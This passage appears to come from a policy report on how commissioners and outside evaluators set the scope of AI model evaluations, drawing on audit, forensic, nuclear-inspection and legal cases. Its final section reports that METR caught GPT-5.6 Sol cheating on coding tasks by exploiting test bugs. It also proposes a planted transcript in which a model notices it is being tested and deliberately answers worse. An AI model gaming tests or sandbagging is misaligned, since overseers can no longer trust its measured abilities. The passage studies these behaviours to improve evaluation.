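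Rothschild also recommended moving a quarter of the Medical Research Council's funds to government departments, which would use the money to commission research. The Spectator (1971), a political weekly, thought this went too far. It agreed that departments were better placed than autonomous research institutes to define some practical projects, but pointed out that the departments would need more scientific expertise of their own to do it.

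This turned out to be a difficulty. The government accepted most of the report in 1972, and Maurice Kogan and Mary Henkel later studied how the principle worked in the Department of Health and Social Security. In *Government and Research* (1983), they found that officials often couldn't specify their needs in the way Rothschild had assumed. Officials needed researchers' help to work out what the problem was, and useful questions tended to emerge from long contact between the two. By the time the book was published, the department had agreed to return the transferred medical research money to the council.

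Kogan and Henkel's findings are about health research in one department, and many of the projects took years. An AI evaluation can be over in weeks, which leaves much less time for a good question to emerge. But officials commissioning AI evaluations seem likely to face the same difficulty as the department, because few know enough about the latest models to list all the questions in advance. This supports regular discussion between commissioner and evaluator more clearly than it supports letting the evaluator add questions freely, since the health department's officials knew things about hospitals and policy that the researchers didn't.

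### National laboratories and defence contractors

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos, and pays universities and companies to run nearly all of them. Laboratory-directed research and development (LDRD) lets a laboratory spend part of its budget on ideas that its scientists propose and its director selects. The people who choose these projects therefore usually work for a contractor, as they would at an AI evaluator.

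The money comes from a charge on the laboratory's other work, so every customer contributes a little and none owns the result. The ceiling has changed several times. In recent years it has been 6% of a laboratory's budget in most cases, while Congress has set a range of 5% to 7% for the three nuclear weapons laboratories. The 5% minimum stops urgent work for customers from gradually taking over the whole budget.

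The department reviews each laboratory's plans every year and must approve individual projects, which normally last no more than three years. Laboratories also can't use the money to top up projects that the government already funds. An AI evaluator with a reserved share would benefit from a similar rule. Assigned work often overruns, and without the rule the evaluator would be tempted to spend its reserve on finishing the uplift study.

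American defence companies have had even more freedom. GAO's historical report *Contractors' Independent Research and Development Program* described research that no contract or grant required. Each company chose its own subjects, to maintain and improve its ability to compete. The Department of Defense and NASA reimbursed much of the cost through payments for other work, up to a ceiling set by formula or negotiated with each company.

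The defence agencies hoped to get new technology and a healthy supply of competing contractors. Governments that buy AI evaluations want much the same thing, because some fields have few suppliers. But a company that picks subjects to improve its competitive position may not pick the ones that matter most to the public. An AI evaluator free to choose its own subjects might develop a test it could sell to developers and neglect a worrying result that had no commercial use. Critics of the defence scheme objected to almost every part of it, from the accounting to the idea that the government should pay for such research at all.

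### What a contractor on a fixed term lacks

The table compares the main arrangements with a question that an outside evaluator adds during an AI contract.

| | EFSA self-task | GAO's own-initiative work | Laboratory-directed research | Question an AI contractor adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | EU regulation | Federal law | Federal law and department rules | Only the contract |
| Share of resources | No limit in the regulation | 5% at most in practice | Up to 6% or 7% | Whatever the contract allows |
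| Who approves it? | EFSA, within its work programme | Comptroller General | Laboratory director and the department | Normally the commissioner |
| Who sees the results? | The public | Usually the public | The department, and often other scientists | The commissioner, unless the contract allows others to |

No law protects a contractor that adds questions, which matters most when the commissioner dislikes one. The European Commission can't stop EFSA from issuing an opinion within its mission, but a commissioner can refuse to pay a contractor for the extra work. The contract could give the evaluator some protection, but only until it expires.

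Giving the contractor a capped share of the budget would be much easier. The cap reassures the commissioner that it will get most of what it paid for, which is probably why Congress tolerates GAO's own projects. However, the same percentage buys far less in a small organisation. The EU consortium on weapons risks has about €600,000 a year, and 6% of that is €36,000. A national laboratory with a budget of $1 billion would have $60 million, enough to fund dozens of projects and accept that many will fail. An evaluator with several government clients could pool a small charge on each contract, as the laboratories do, but one with a single contract could not.

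Contractors are also in a weaker position to get added questions approved. EFSA's board includes many interests besides the Commission, and GAO's head can act without asking the member of Congress who made the original request. In an AI contract, the office that wrote the set questions will usually decide whether they were adequate. That office may be fair, but it has an obvious reason to prefer its own list.

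At public bodies, publication is a partial check on experts' freedom to add questions. Anyone can read an EFSA opinion or a GAO report and complain that it was a waste of money. If an AI contractor's results go only to the commissioner, outsiders can't judge whether the contractor's extra questions were useful or self-serving, or whether the commissioner ignored a good one.

Access may be the hardest thing to replace. GAO has broad rights to information from federal agencies, and a national laboratory can use its own equipment. An AI contractor still depends on the developer's cooperation, even with money, time and the commissioner's approval.

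## Cases in which the scope was too narrow or grew too wide

Professional rules that seem sensible can fail when a customer wants a cheap answer or an investigator finds something new. In five well-documented cases, someone limited an inspection too narrowly, a court had to decide how far an inspector should look, or an investigation kept growing. None involved AI, so they apply to AI evaluation only by analogy.

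### The factory audits at Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza was a building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, that housed several garment factories. It collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Doorey (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, uses a Canadian judgment about the disaster to reconstruct what one set of auditors had looked at.

Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer, bought clothes from a manufacturer called New Wave, which had factories on several floors of a building. In 2011 Loblaw hired Bureau Veritas, an inspection company, to audit its suppliers. Loblaw chose the basic audit, for which the factory paid $1,200. It covered Loblaw's code of conduct, local labour and safety laws, and international labour standards. For another $2,000, Bureau Veritas would also have checked the building's construction and structural integrity.

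The auditors visited New Wave in 2011 and 2012 and reported 30 violations of Loblaw's code. New Wave couldn't produce its factory licence, which the auditors placed in their second-highest risk category. They also noted that another storey was under construction, and they photographed floors that jutted out over the original building. According to Doorey, neither Loblaw nor Bureau Veritas followed up on any of the violations.

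Loblaw had reason to worry about building safety. Two other multi-storey garment factories in Bangladesh had collapsed in 2005 and 2006, killing 87 people in total. In 2010, unions and campaign groups asked foreign buyers to press for an urgent safety review of such buildings. Six days after Rana Plaza fell, Loblaw's staff met Bureau Veritas to discuss the wider audit. Loblaw's chairman soon told shareholders that the company's audits did not cover structural integrity.

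The narrow scope was probably one cause of the deaths. The owner had built Rana Plaza on a former pond without proper approvals. It was meant for shops and offices, and couldn't bear the weight and vibration of industrial machinery. A competent engineer would probably have noticed some of this. But when cracks appeared in the columns the day before the collapse, officials did order everyone out. The owner then claimed that engineers had approved the building, and managers told the workers to come back. So a structural audit would have saved lives only if someone had acted on it. Loblaw was well placed to do so, since its orders made up about half of New Wave's work, but it hadn't acted on the missing licence.

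Survivors and relatives sued both companies in Ontario and lost. In 2018 the province's Court of Appeal held that Bureau Veritas owed them no duty of care, because it had never undertaken to inspect the structure. Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party* summarises the judges' reasoning that no precedent made a service provider liable to outsiders for work beyond its "limited retainer". The Supreme Court of Canada (2019) declined to hear a further appeal. The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether a wider audit would have prevented the deaths. But the ruling suggests that, in Ontario at least, an evaluator that keeps to a narrow task faces little risk of liability to the people its report fails to protect. A commissioner that wants the evaluator to look further will have to put that in the contract.

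A different auditor, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, examined Phantom Apparels, another factory in the building, in June 2012. Campaigners and survivors later complained to the German government that the audit had missed labour abuses. According to OECD Watch, they also complained that the audit report called the building's construction quality good. If it did, that was worse than leaving structural safety out, because a reader could have taken a passing remark for a finding.

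The two sides describe the outcome of that complaint differently. TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* (2018) presents the government's final statement as ruling out joint responsibility for the collapse. ECCHR, one of the complainants, emphasises in *German Ministry of Economic Affairs acknowledges need for reform of factory audits* (2018) the recommendation that the industry discuss whether audit reports should be more transparent and whether factory owners should pay for them. These accounts are compatible, since an auditor can be cleared of blame for a disaster even if the system under which it was hired needs reform.

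### Forensic tests bought one at a time

Police forces in England and Wales are more like a government commissioning an AI evaluation than Loblaw was, because they are public authorities that choose the questions and pay outside laboratories to answer them. The government-owned Forensic Science Service did most of this work until it closed in March 2012, when private laboratories took over. *Forensic Science in England and Wales* (2025), by the Westminster Commission on Forensic Science, describes how contracts turned much of forensic work into standard, individually priced tests. A police force could then choose which tests to buy, how many, and from whom.

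The commission, set up by a group of parliamentarians concerned with miscarriages of justice, gives an example in which someone was accused of kicking a victim. The police sent the laboratory the suspect's shoes but not the trousers, which limited what the scientist could conclude. In other cases, police staff take a swab from an item and send only the swab, so the laboratory can test the stain but can't see where it was or whether it was part of a pattern. Scientists told the commission that they received items one by one, with little context, and that one laboratory had received complaints for asking too many questions in sexual offence cases.

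Scientists given narrow orders can also miss evidence they would otherwise find indirectly. Angela Gallop, a forensic scientist who co-chaired the commission, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic science* (2025) inquiry about the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a teenager killed in a racist attack in London in 1993. Her team looked directly for blood and missed it, as earlier scientists had, but found it later while searching for textile fibres. If the police had ordered only a blood test, they would have received an honest but mistaken negative result.

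Gallop's team needed the freedom to choose its methods in order to find the blood, but the question remained whether the suspects had been in contact with the victim. She also recommends choosing tests by comparing the prosecution's account with the defence's and asking what evidence would distinguish them, whereas police forces tend to ask what would prove their own theory. In the biology case, a commissioner could make a similar mistake by ordering only the exam-style questions and never seeing what the model tells volunteers.

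A limited budget for tests can also affect what evidence survives. Carole McCartney, a law professor and another member of the commission, told the Lords that crime scene examiners sometimes don't collect samples because they know nobody will pay to test them. A later investigator can't go back for those samples. AI evaluators can avoid this loss fairly easily by keeping complete transcripts, including the parts that no set question covers.

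It is harder to say how much of the damage comes from buying tests separately. The police had been paying for individual services since 1991, and attendance at crime scenes halved between 1989–90 and 1994–95, long before the Forensic Science Service closed. Spending on outside forensic work fell by 40% between 2010 and 2016. *Forensic science and the criminal justice system*, the report of a 2019 UK House of Lords inquiry, blames the combination of budget cuts and reorganisation, as well as inconsistent commissioning by 43 police authorities. Gallop, who is known for setting up and running laboratories, thinks the private market worked very well in the 2000s and that the problem is how the government funds and governs it.

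Peter Sullivan was convicted in 1987 and Andrew Malkinson in 2004, so the closure in 2012 can't explain the best-known miscarriages of justice in this debate. Gallop described more recent "near misses", in which a scientist working for the defence caught a problem shortly before trial. These are worrying, but the evidence that narrow testing has led to wrongful convictions since the closure is mostly expert testimony. The Lords committee found that testimony persuasive. WiredGov's *Collapsing forensic science system is a national scandal in the making* reports that the committee's 2026 review found "little to contradict" Gallop's view that the system is failing everyone who relies on it.

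Police and scientists have done better when they planned the work together. In one project that the Westminster Commission on Forensic Science praises, they cut the time for drug tests from 100 days to three, so police could use the results when deciding whether to charge or bail a suspect. The scientists had helped to design the task, so neither side needed the right to add questions on its own. The project later stopped, at least temporarily, over funding.

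### Nuclear inspections in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Before 1991, its agreement with Iraq covered all the nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities, but in practice its inspectors counted the material at the sites Iraq had declared. In November 1990 they inspected Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and accounted for all the declared reactor fuel.

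That answer was correct, but the question had become almost irrelevant, because Iraq was secretly developing ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, and was building enrichment plants at two sites it hadn't declared. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the inspectors much greater powers. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

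The IAEA already had the legal power to request a "special inspection" when a country's information wasn't adequate, but it had never used that power to look for undeclared sites in Iraq. It also had no intelligence service, member states were reluctant to confront Iraq, and Iraq worked hard to hide its nuclear weapons programme. A broader mandate alone therefore wouldn't have been enough to uncover the programme. An AI evaluator with a broad contract could have the same trouble if it only tests the models and settings that the developer offers.

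The IAEA's governing board confirmed the agency's right to special inspections in 1992. Analysis of samples from North Korea suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted, so in 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had found a mismatch during routine work and reasonably asked to look further, as the evaluator in the biology case might, but they couldn't force North Korea to let them in.

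In 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a country can accept on top of its existing agreement. The country must then declare much more, including uranium mines, some research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples that might reveal undeclared work.

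The protocol also limits these powers. Inspectors may not check the additional declarations "mechanistically or systematically". At many places they need a particular question or inconsistency to justify a visit, and the country normally gets a chance to explain it first. The country can arrange the visit so that inspectors don't see commercial secrets or sensitive information about weapons. A similar rule for AI would let an evaluator ask for extra access after finding a mismatch, without letting it search the developer's systems freely.

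More than 140 countries now have such a protocol in force, but it is voluntary, and a government with something to hide has a reason to stay out. Developers with something to hide would likewise have a reason to refuse extra access for evaluators if an AI testing regime made that access voluntary.

### A certifier's duty to act on evidence

TÜV Rheinland was also the certifier in a scandal over breast implants. EU law at the time required implant makers to pay an approved private body to assess their quality systems before they could sell their products. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), hired TÜV Rheinland to do this. In 2010 the French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone.

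Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the company would have uncovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice how much the law had required the certifier to do.

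In February 2017, the EU court held in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or search the manufacturer's business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not comply with the rules had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. It had powers to demand information, make surprise visits and withdraw the certificate, so it couldn't rely on its usual checks alone.

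Under the ruling, national law determines whether a negligent certifier must compensate patients. Schmitt lost in Germany later that year because there was no evidence in her case that TÜV Rheinland had received such a warning. The Paris Court of Appeal, however, found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent over the same company's implants.

If AI evaluators followed the same principle, they would have much the same duty as accountants who give assurance. The evaluator in the biology case would have to look into the mismatch but not run hacking tests. The certifier's duty concerned the implants' compliance with the rules, which it had agreed to assess. By contrast, Bureau Veritas had evidence about a subject outside its task, so the ruling might not have helped the workers at Rana Plaza even if it had applied there.

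A serious weakness of this principle is that a certifier can reduce its duties by looking less. If it gives notice of every visit and never opens the accounts, it is unlikely to find evidence of fraud. EU legislators addressed this by changing what certifiers must do. The Medical Device Regulation, adopted two months after the judgment, requires them to visit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of its products. A government commissioning an AI evaluation could likewise require the evaluator to read a random sample of transcripts, instead of relying on it to find the important ones by chance.

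### How the Whitewater investigation grew

American law used to let a panel of three judges appoint an "independent counsel", a prosecutor who investigated senior officials and whom the president couldn't easily dismiss. In August 1994 the panel chose Kenneth Starr to take over an inquiry into Bill and Hillary Clinton's investment in Whitewater, an Arkansas property company, and its links to a failed savings bank. The investigation then took on one new subject after another:

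- In March 1996, whether a White House official had lied about the dismissal of the staff of its travel office.
- In June 1996, how the White House had obtained FBI files on people who had worked for earlier Republican administrations.
- In October 1996, whether a former White House lawyer had lied to Congress about the hiring of the official who collected those files.
- In January 1998, whether Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern, or anyone else had lied or obstructed justice in a sexual harassment lawsuit against the president.

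Starr couldn't add these subjects himself. The attorney general, Janet Reno, had to ask the judges for each extension, and the judges had to grant it. But in the Lewinsky matter, his office began to gather evidence before it had permission. A colleague of Lewinsky's brought it her own recordings on 12 January, and the next day she secretly recorded another conversation for the investigators. A couple of days later, they asked the Justice Department for authority, citing as a link to their existing work that a friend of the president had helped both Lewinsky and a Whitewater witness to find jobs.

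Starr's report to Congress in September 1998 was almost entirely about Lewinsky. The House impeached the president and the Senate acquitted him. Starr's office had won convictions against several people over the Arkansas dealings, including the state's governor, but in 2000 his successor concluded there was too little evidence to charge either Clinton over Whitewater. The investigation cost about $70 million in total.

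The new questions had some basis, since a federal judge later held the president in contempt for giving false testimony about Lewinsky. Many people still felt that the investigators had gone looking for something to charge him with, and the law did little to discourage that. Starr had no fixed budget or deadline, and no other cases competing for his staff's time. Reno had to give great weight to his views about an extension. She was also a member of the president's cabinet, so a refusal would have looked like an attempt to protect him. The approval requirement was therefore a weak check, even though two separate authorities had to agree.

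By 1999 Reno and Starr were advising Congress not to renew the law, and it expired that June. The Justice Department replaced it with its own rules for a "special counsel". The attorney general now gives the special counsel a specific factual statement of the matter to investigate. The special counsel can also investigate attempts to obstruct the investigation, such as perjury, without further approval. A special counsel who comes across something else must consult the attorney general, who can add it to the investigation or give it to someone else. The special counsel must also propose a budget within 60 days, and the attorney general decides each year whether the investigation should continue.

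Being able to give a new matter to someone else would be useful in AI evaluation. If the evaluator in the biology case suspects that the model also holds back in hacking tests, the commissioner can pass the suspicion to a cyber security team. That team has the right skills, and the biology evaluator cannot create more work for itself. However, this gives control back to the commissioner, who might prefer not to know. The Justice Department's rules partly address this problem by requiring the attorney general to tell Congress, at the end of the investigation, about any proposed step he or she blocked as inappropriate.

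An AI evaluator has much less power than a prosecutor, so an evaluation that grew too wide would normally waste money and annoy a developer but not threaten anyone's liberty. Whitewater is most relevant where the law compels the developer to cooperate. An expert with access to a model's weights and source code could find plenty to investigate, and the developer would have good reason to want a clear statement of what is being evaluated.

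### The narrow jobs that nobody investigates

These cases became well documented because something went badly wrong or a dispute reached the courts. Thousands of factory audits covered working hours and ignored buildings that never collapsed, and nobody holds inquiries into those audits. Wasteful additions to scope also tend to escape attention, unless they lead to something as dramatic as an impeachment. Several of the roughly twenty independent counsel investigations under the old law ended quietly without charges, so Whitewater doesn't show that such investigations usually spread.

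Hindsight also makes the missing question look obvious. A commissioner that paid for every inexpensive and sensible addition would soon have an expensive evaluation. Loblaw bought from 73 factories in Bangladesh between 2007 and 2013, and one structural check at each would have cost $146,000 in total, or about a cent for each of the roughly 13.5 million garments it imported from them. But in 2012 a fire at another Bangladeshi factory killed 112 workers, and a buyer could have made an equally good case for spending the money on fire exits.

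A commissioner needs to know how often extras find something to decide which are worthwhile. Rana Plaza is unusual because its aftermath provided a rough answer. Clothing brands and unions set up the Bangladesh Accord, an enforceable safety agreement, and its engineers had inspected 1,106 factories by October 2014. They found 17 buildings so weak that production had to stop, or about one in 65. At Bureau Veritas's price of $2,000 per structural check, a buyer would have paid about $130,000 for each such building found. The Accord's inspections may well have been more thorough and more expensive, but the checks would have been a bargain even at several times the price.

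That calculation supports structural checks in Bangladesh much better than the collapse alone does. It also supports adding them to the set task for every factory, since they were worth paying for even when auditors had no particular suspicion. Nobody has published comparable figures for AI evaluations. A government could start to produce them by taking a random sample of completed evaluations, including ones that seemed to go well, and paying a second team to look for important things the set questions missed.

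## Experiments on how the task and the payer affect findings

Case records can't show what the same experts would have reported under different rules. Researchers can test this by changing only who pays the experts or what they have to look for. None of the experiments in this section involved AI evaluators.

### Auditors and factories in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private firm visits three times a year, measures a standard list of pollutants and sends its report to the factory and the state regulator. Under the usual system, the factory chooses and pays the firm. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

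Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something different. Of 473 factories, they randomly put 233 under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
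- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also made surprise visits to factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 28.8 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the engineers' measurements. The new rules cut that gap by 23.4 points, or 81%.

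Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have come from more honest firms signing up for the new system.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator rarely threatened to close a factory that was slightly over the limit, but usually took severe action when readings were more than ten times the limit, so the dirtiest factories faced the greatest risk from an honest report. The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1%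 of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform worked, because every factory under the new rules got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately, and they expected the parts to depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with checks. Some evidence suggests that the bonus helped, since reported pollution at these factories rose by 0.26 standard deviations when it began. But the bonus began for everyone at once, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have caused the rise.

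An AI evaluator paid by a government already has one of the protections in this package, so the experiment gives more reason to worry about evaluations that developers commission than about those that governments commission. Governments could still copy the checks by paying another team to rerun a randomly chosen fifth of the evaluator's tests.

The auditors in Gujarat had a reasonable list of pollutants to measure but often reported false readings, and a longer list would probably have produced more of them. A commissioner that doubts whether it is getting honest answers to its set questions should fix that problem before it pays for answers to more questions.

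The bonus also depended only on the listed pollutants. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict that this made auditors less likely to mention anything else, such as a leaking drum of some other chemical, but the experiment didn't measure whether it did.

### The same files for the prosecution and the defence

An evaluator that takes no money from developers still has a client it may want to please. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, studied this problem among psychologists and psychiatrists who assess how dangerous offenders are. They paid 108 of them to score the same case files, and deceived them into thinking they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. According to the conference abstract in AAFS (2014), the four files all concerned sex offenders, and the researchers assigned the experts to sides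 at random.

The experts scored each offender on two instruments. The PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits, requires judgements such as whether someone is "glib". The Static-99R estimates the risk of another offence and requires much less judgement, since it relies mainly on facts such as age and previous convictions.

Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that in three of the four cases, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than the defense's experts did, on a scale of 0 to 40. If a court had heard one randomly chosen expert from each side, the prosecution's score would have been more than six points higher nearly a third of the time. The Static-99R scores differed less. RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has* (2013), a republished blog post, reports that the difference was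 statistically significant in only one of the four cases.

The largest differences in the study were 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that means about 80% of the prosecution's experts scored an offender above the average score from the defence's experts.

These results don't show which side was biased, or whether both were, because no comparison group worked for a neutral client. They also don't fully separate the effect of loyalty from that of money because, according to RSOL Wisconsin, the deception included a hint of more work if the consultation went well. A contractor hoping for another government contract is in a similar position, so the hint makes the study more relevant to AI evaluation but less useful for explaining the bias.

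Few of the experts seem to have recognised the bias in themselves. The researchers later sent them their scores for comparison, and Pacific Standard reports that they still thought it was other people who were at risk of bias. An evaluator's sincere belief in its own neutrality is therefore weak evidence that its findings are neutral.

The bias can affect which evidence experts emphasise without changing their scores. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child sexual abuse case. They randomly told each participant that the client was the defence, a lawyer on the prosecution's side, or the court. All three groups rated the allegation about equally credible, but participants told the client was the defence emphasised evidence against the allegation more than those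 told it was the prosecution-side lawyer.

Otzipka and Volbert also asked half the participants to use a method designed for intelligence analysts, which compares each piece of evidence with every possible explanation. The method did not significantly change participants' ratings or the evidence they emphasised. The study was smaller than the researchers had planned, so it may have missed a modest effect. Earlier experiments also had mixed results. One team biased its participants with letters that argued the client's position, but another team tried letters and failed to bias its participants.

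Random assignment also leaves out the effect of experts choosing their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Strong opponents of the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence than for the prosecution, and more likely to turn down death penalty cases altogether. In AI evaluation, people who worry about engineered pandemics may be more likely to bid for biology contracts, so a commissioner could receive alarming results even if nobody is trying to please it.

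A government is usually less partisan than a prosecutor, but it may still want a particular answer. It might hope that a foreign model looks unsafe, or that a model it already uses looks safe. The difference between the two instruments suggests that this would matter most when scoring relies on the marker's judgement. In the biology case, marking exam answers against a fixed scheme resembles scoring the Static-99R, while judging whether a volunteer's plan would have worked is more like scoring the PCL-R. Evaluators can protect such judgements by not telling markers whether the volunteer used the model or which developer made it.

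Own-initiative questions are harder to protect, because choosing them takes judgement. An evaluator that wants to please the commissioner could add only questions likely to produce welcome answers. The German experiment suggests a similar danger in reporting, since an evaluator could give the correct uplift figure but put the awkward mismatch in an appendix. Permission to add questions therefore doesn't make an evaluator independent of the commissioner. A duty to report out-of-scope findings would help more, because it leaves the evaluator less choice about what to mention.

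### A gorilla in a lung scan

Even an honest evaluator with no stake in the result may miss something because it is looking for something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video and count a team's basketball passes, and about half fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

In 2013 the psychologists Drew, Võ and Wolfe tried a version of this on 24 radiologists. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of such studies, describes the experiment. The radiologists searched five sets of lung scans for nodules, which are small growths that may be cancerous. The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) missed it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly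 at it.

The eye-tracking result suggests that a reviewer can look straight at the crucial passage in a transcript without noticing anything strange. A record that someone reviewed every transcript therefore doesn't show that they would have noticed a problem nobody had asked them to look for.

This was a small study, and Hults and colleagues complain that it didn't specify exactly how the researchers decided who had noticed the gorilla. A gorilla also isn't a sign of disease, so a radiologist could miss one and still be good at finding real illnesses. Later studies partly answer these objections. In an online survey of 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees, only 34 (about 5%) reported a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray. In another study, which used a real medical problem, 50 radiologists searched for lung nodules in a series of scans. The last scan showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph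 nodes. Thirty-three radiologists didn't report the mass, and 15 didn't report the lymph nodes.

This problem would be hard to solve by hiring better people. Standard measures of cognitive ability hardly predict who will notice an unexpected object, according to a meta-analysis that Hults and colleagues cite. Skilled basketball players were more likely than novices to notice the gorilla in the video, but *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* concludes that expertise can also make people miss more.

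Adding reviewers would help only somewhat. Each radiologist had a 34% chance of reporting the breast mass, so if three radiologists' misses were independent, at least one would report it 71% of the time. But people with the same instructions probably miss many of the same things. Hults and colleagues suggest a further review by someone with different expectations or goals. In the biology case, the commissioner could give some of the transcripts to someone who isn't scoring biology.

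### Whether broader instructions help

Telling people what else to look for can make a large difference. In one study that Hults and colleagues describe, neuroradiologists missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients during routine readings of brain scans. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion identified an average of 55.5 patients as having at least one. All the patients were known to have lesions, so the comparison doesn't show how many false alarms the instruction would cause among healthy people.

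Naming a target doesn't always improve detection. In another study, researchers told some radiologists that the scans came from kidney donors and told others that they came from liver donors. The radiologists searched the relevant organ more thoroughly but detected about as many abnormalities in the other one.

Neither study tested a general instruction to report anything odd, which is closer to what an evaluator would ask of its reviewers. An experiment that showed surgeons a video of an operation, with a swab at the edge of the picture, came somewhat nearer to testing this. Of those who had to count the movements of two instruments, 8% noticed the swab, compared with 47% of those who simply watched. Both groups noticed a suture in the centre of the picture about equally often.

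This suggests that people notice more when they have some time without a demanding task, so an evaluator might have someone read a sample of transcripts without scoring them. The result doesn't show whether looking for other things harms accuracy on the main task, because the surgeons who only watched had no main task.

Research on surgical equipment suggests that a tool can improve people's performance on a task while making them less likely to notice unexpected problems. Surgeons steered a camera through a model head in which the researchers had left a stray screw and an unexpected complication. Those with an augmented display, which outlined important structures on the picture, steered more accurately, but only one of 15 noticed either problem, compared with 12 of 17 surgeons with an ordinary display. Automated grading makes scoring quicker and more consistent, but it could have a similar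 effect on AI evaluators, because those who see only a table of scores won't read the model's strange answers.

Broader searches also create problems after they end. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains that radiologists are normally expected to report significant findings outside the main purpose of a scan, and that many of these turn out to need no action. They can still cause unnecessary worry and treatment. A commissioner that asks for every oddity in thousands of transcripts may likewise get more reports than it can investigate. The evaluator should therefore say how serious each oddity seems.

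### A planted transcript

A commissioner could measure much of this directly. It might give reviewers 50 transcripts to mark for biological accuracy, including a planted one in which the model writes that it is probably being tested and then gives a worse answer. Every reviewer would get the marking scheme, and a randomly chosen half would also get instructions to report anything strange. The commissioner could then compare how many in each group noticed the remark, how accurately they marked the biology, and how many harmless oddities they reported.

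If 20% of one group and 50% of the other would notice the remark, the experiment would need about 40 reviewers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each person could take part only once, because anyone who knew about the planted transcript would look for another. Finding 80 specialists in such a small field might be hard, but biology graduates could be the reviewers in a first version.

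## AI evaluations that found more than they were asked to find

In 2026, several published evaluations of AI models found things nobody had asked about. These evaluations resemble a government's AI evaluation more than factory audits or lung scans do, but no government had commissioned any of them from an outsider. METR chose its own question about an OpenAI model. After a hacking incident, two METR staff members and a researcher from another organisation agreed their questions with OpenAI, the company they were investigating. AISI designed tests for its own staff to run, and CAISI's staff likewise carried out the evaluation of Chinese models.

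An out-of-scope finding can change the answer to the set question or raise a new question. The mismatch in the biology case does both, because it casts doubt on the uplift figure and raises questions about hacking tests. An evaluator that ignores a finding that changes the answer gives the commissioner a wrong answer. If it ignores a new question, its answer is still right, but it may have left out the most important thing it noticed.

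### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that METR's "50% time horizon" is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

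In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on its attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided access to the model, including its raw reasoning and a version without guardrails, but METR used its own standard tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes these as over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. The evaluation wasn't meant to measure cheating, but METR had to decide how to score those attempts before it could calculate a time horizon.

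| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
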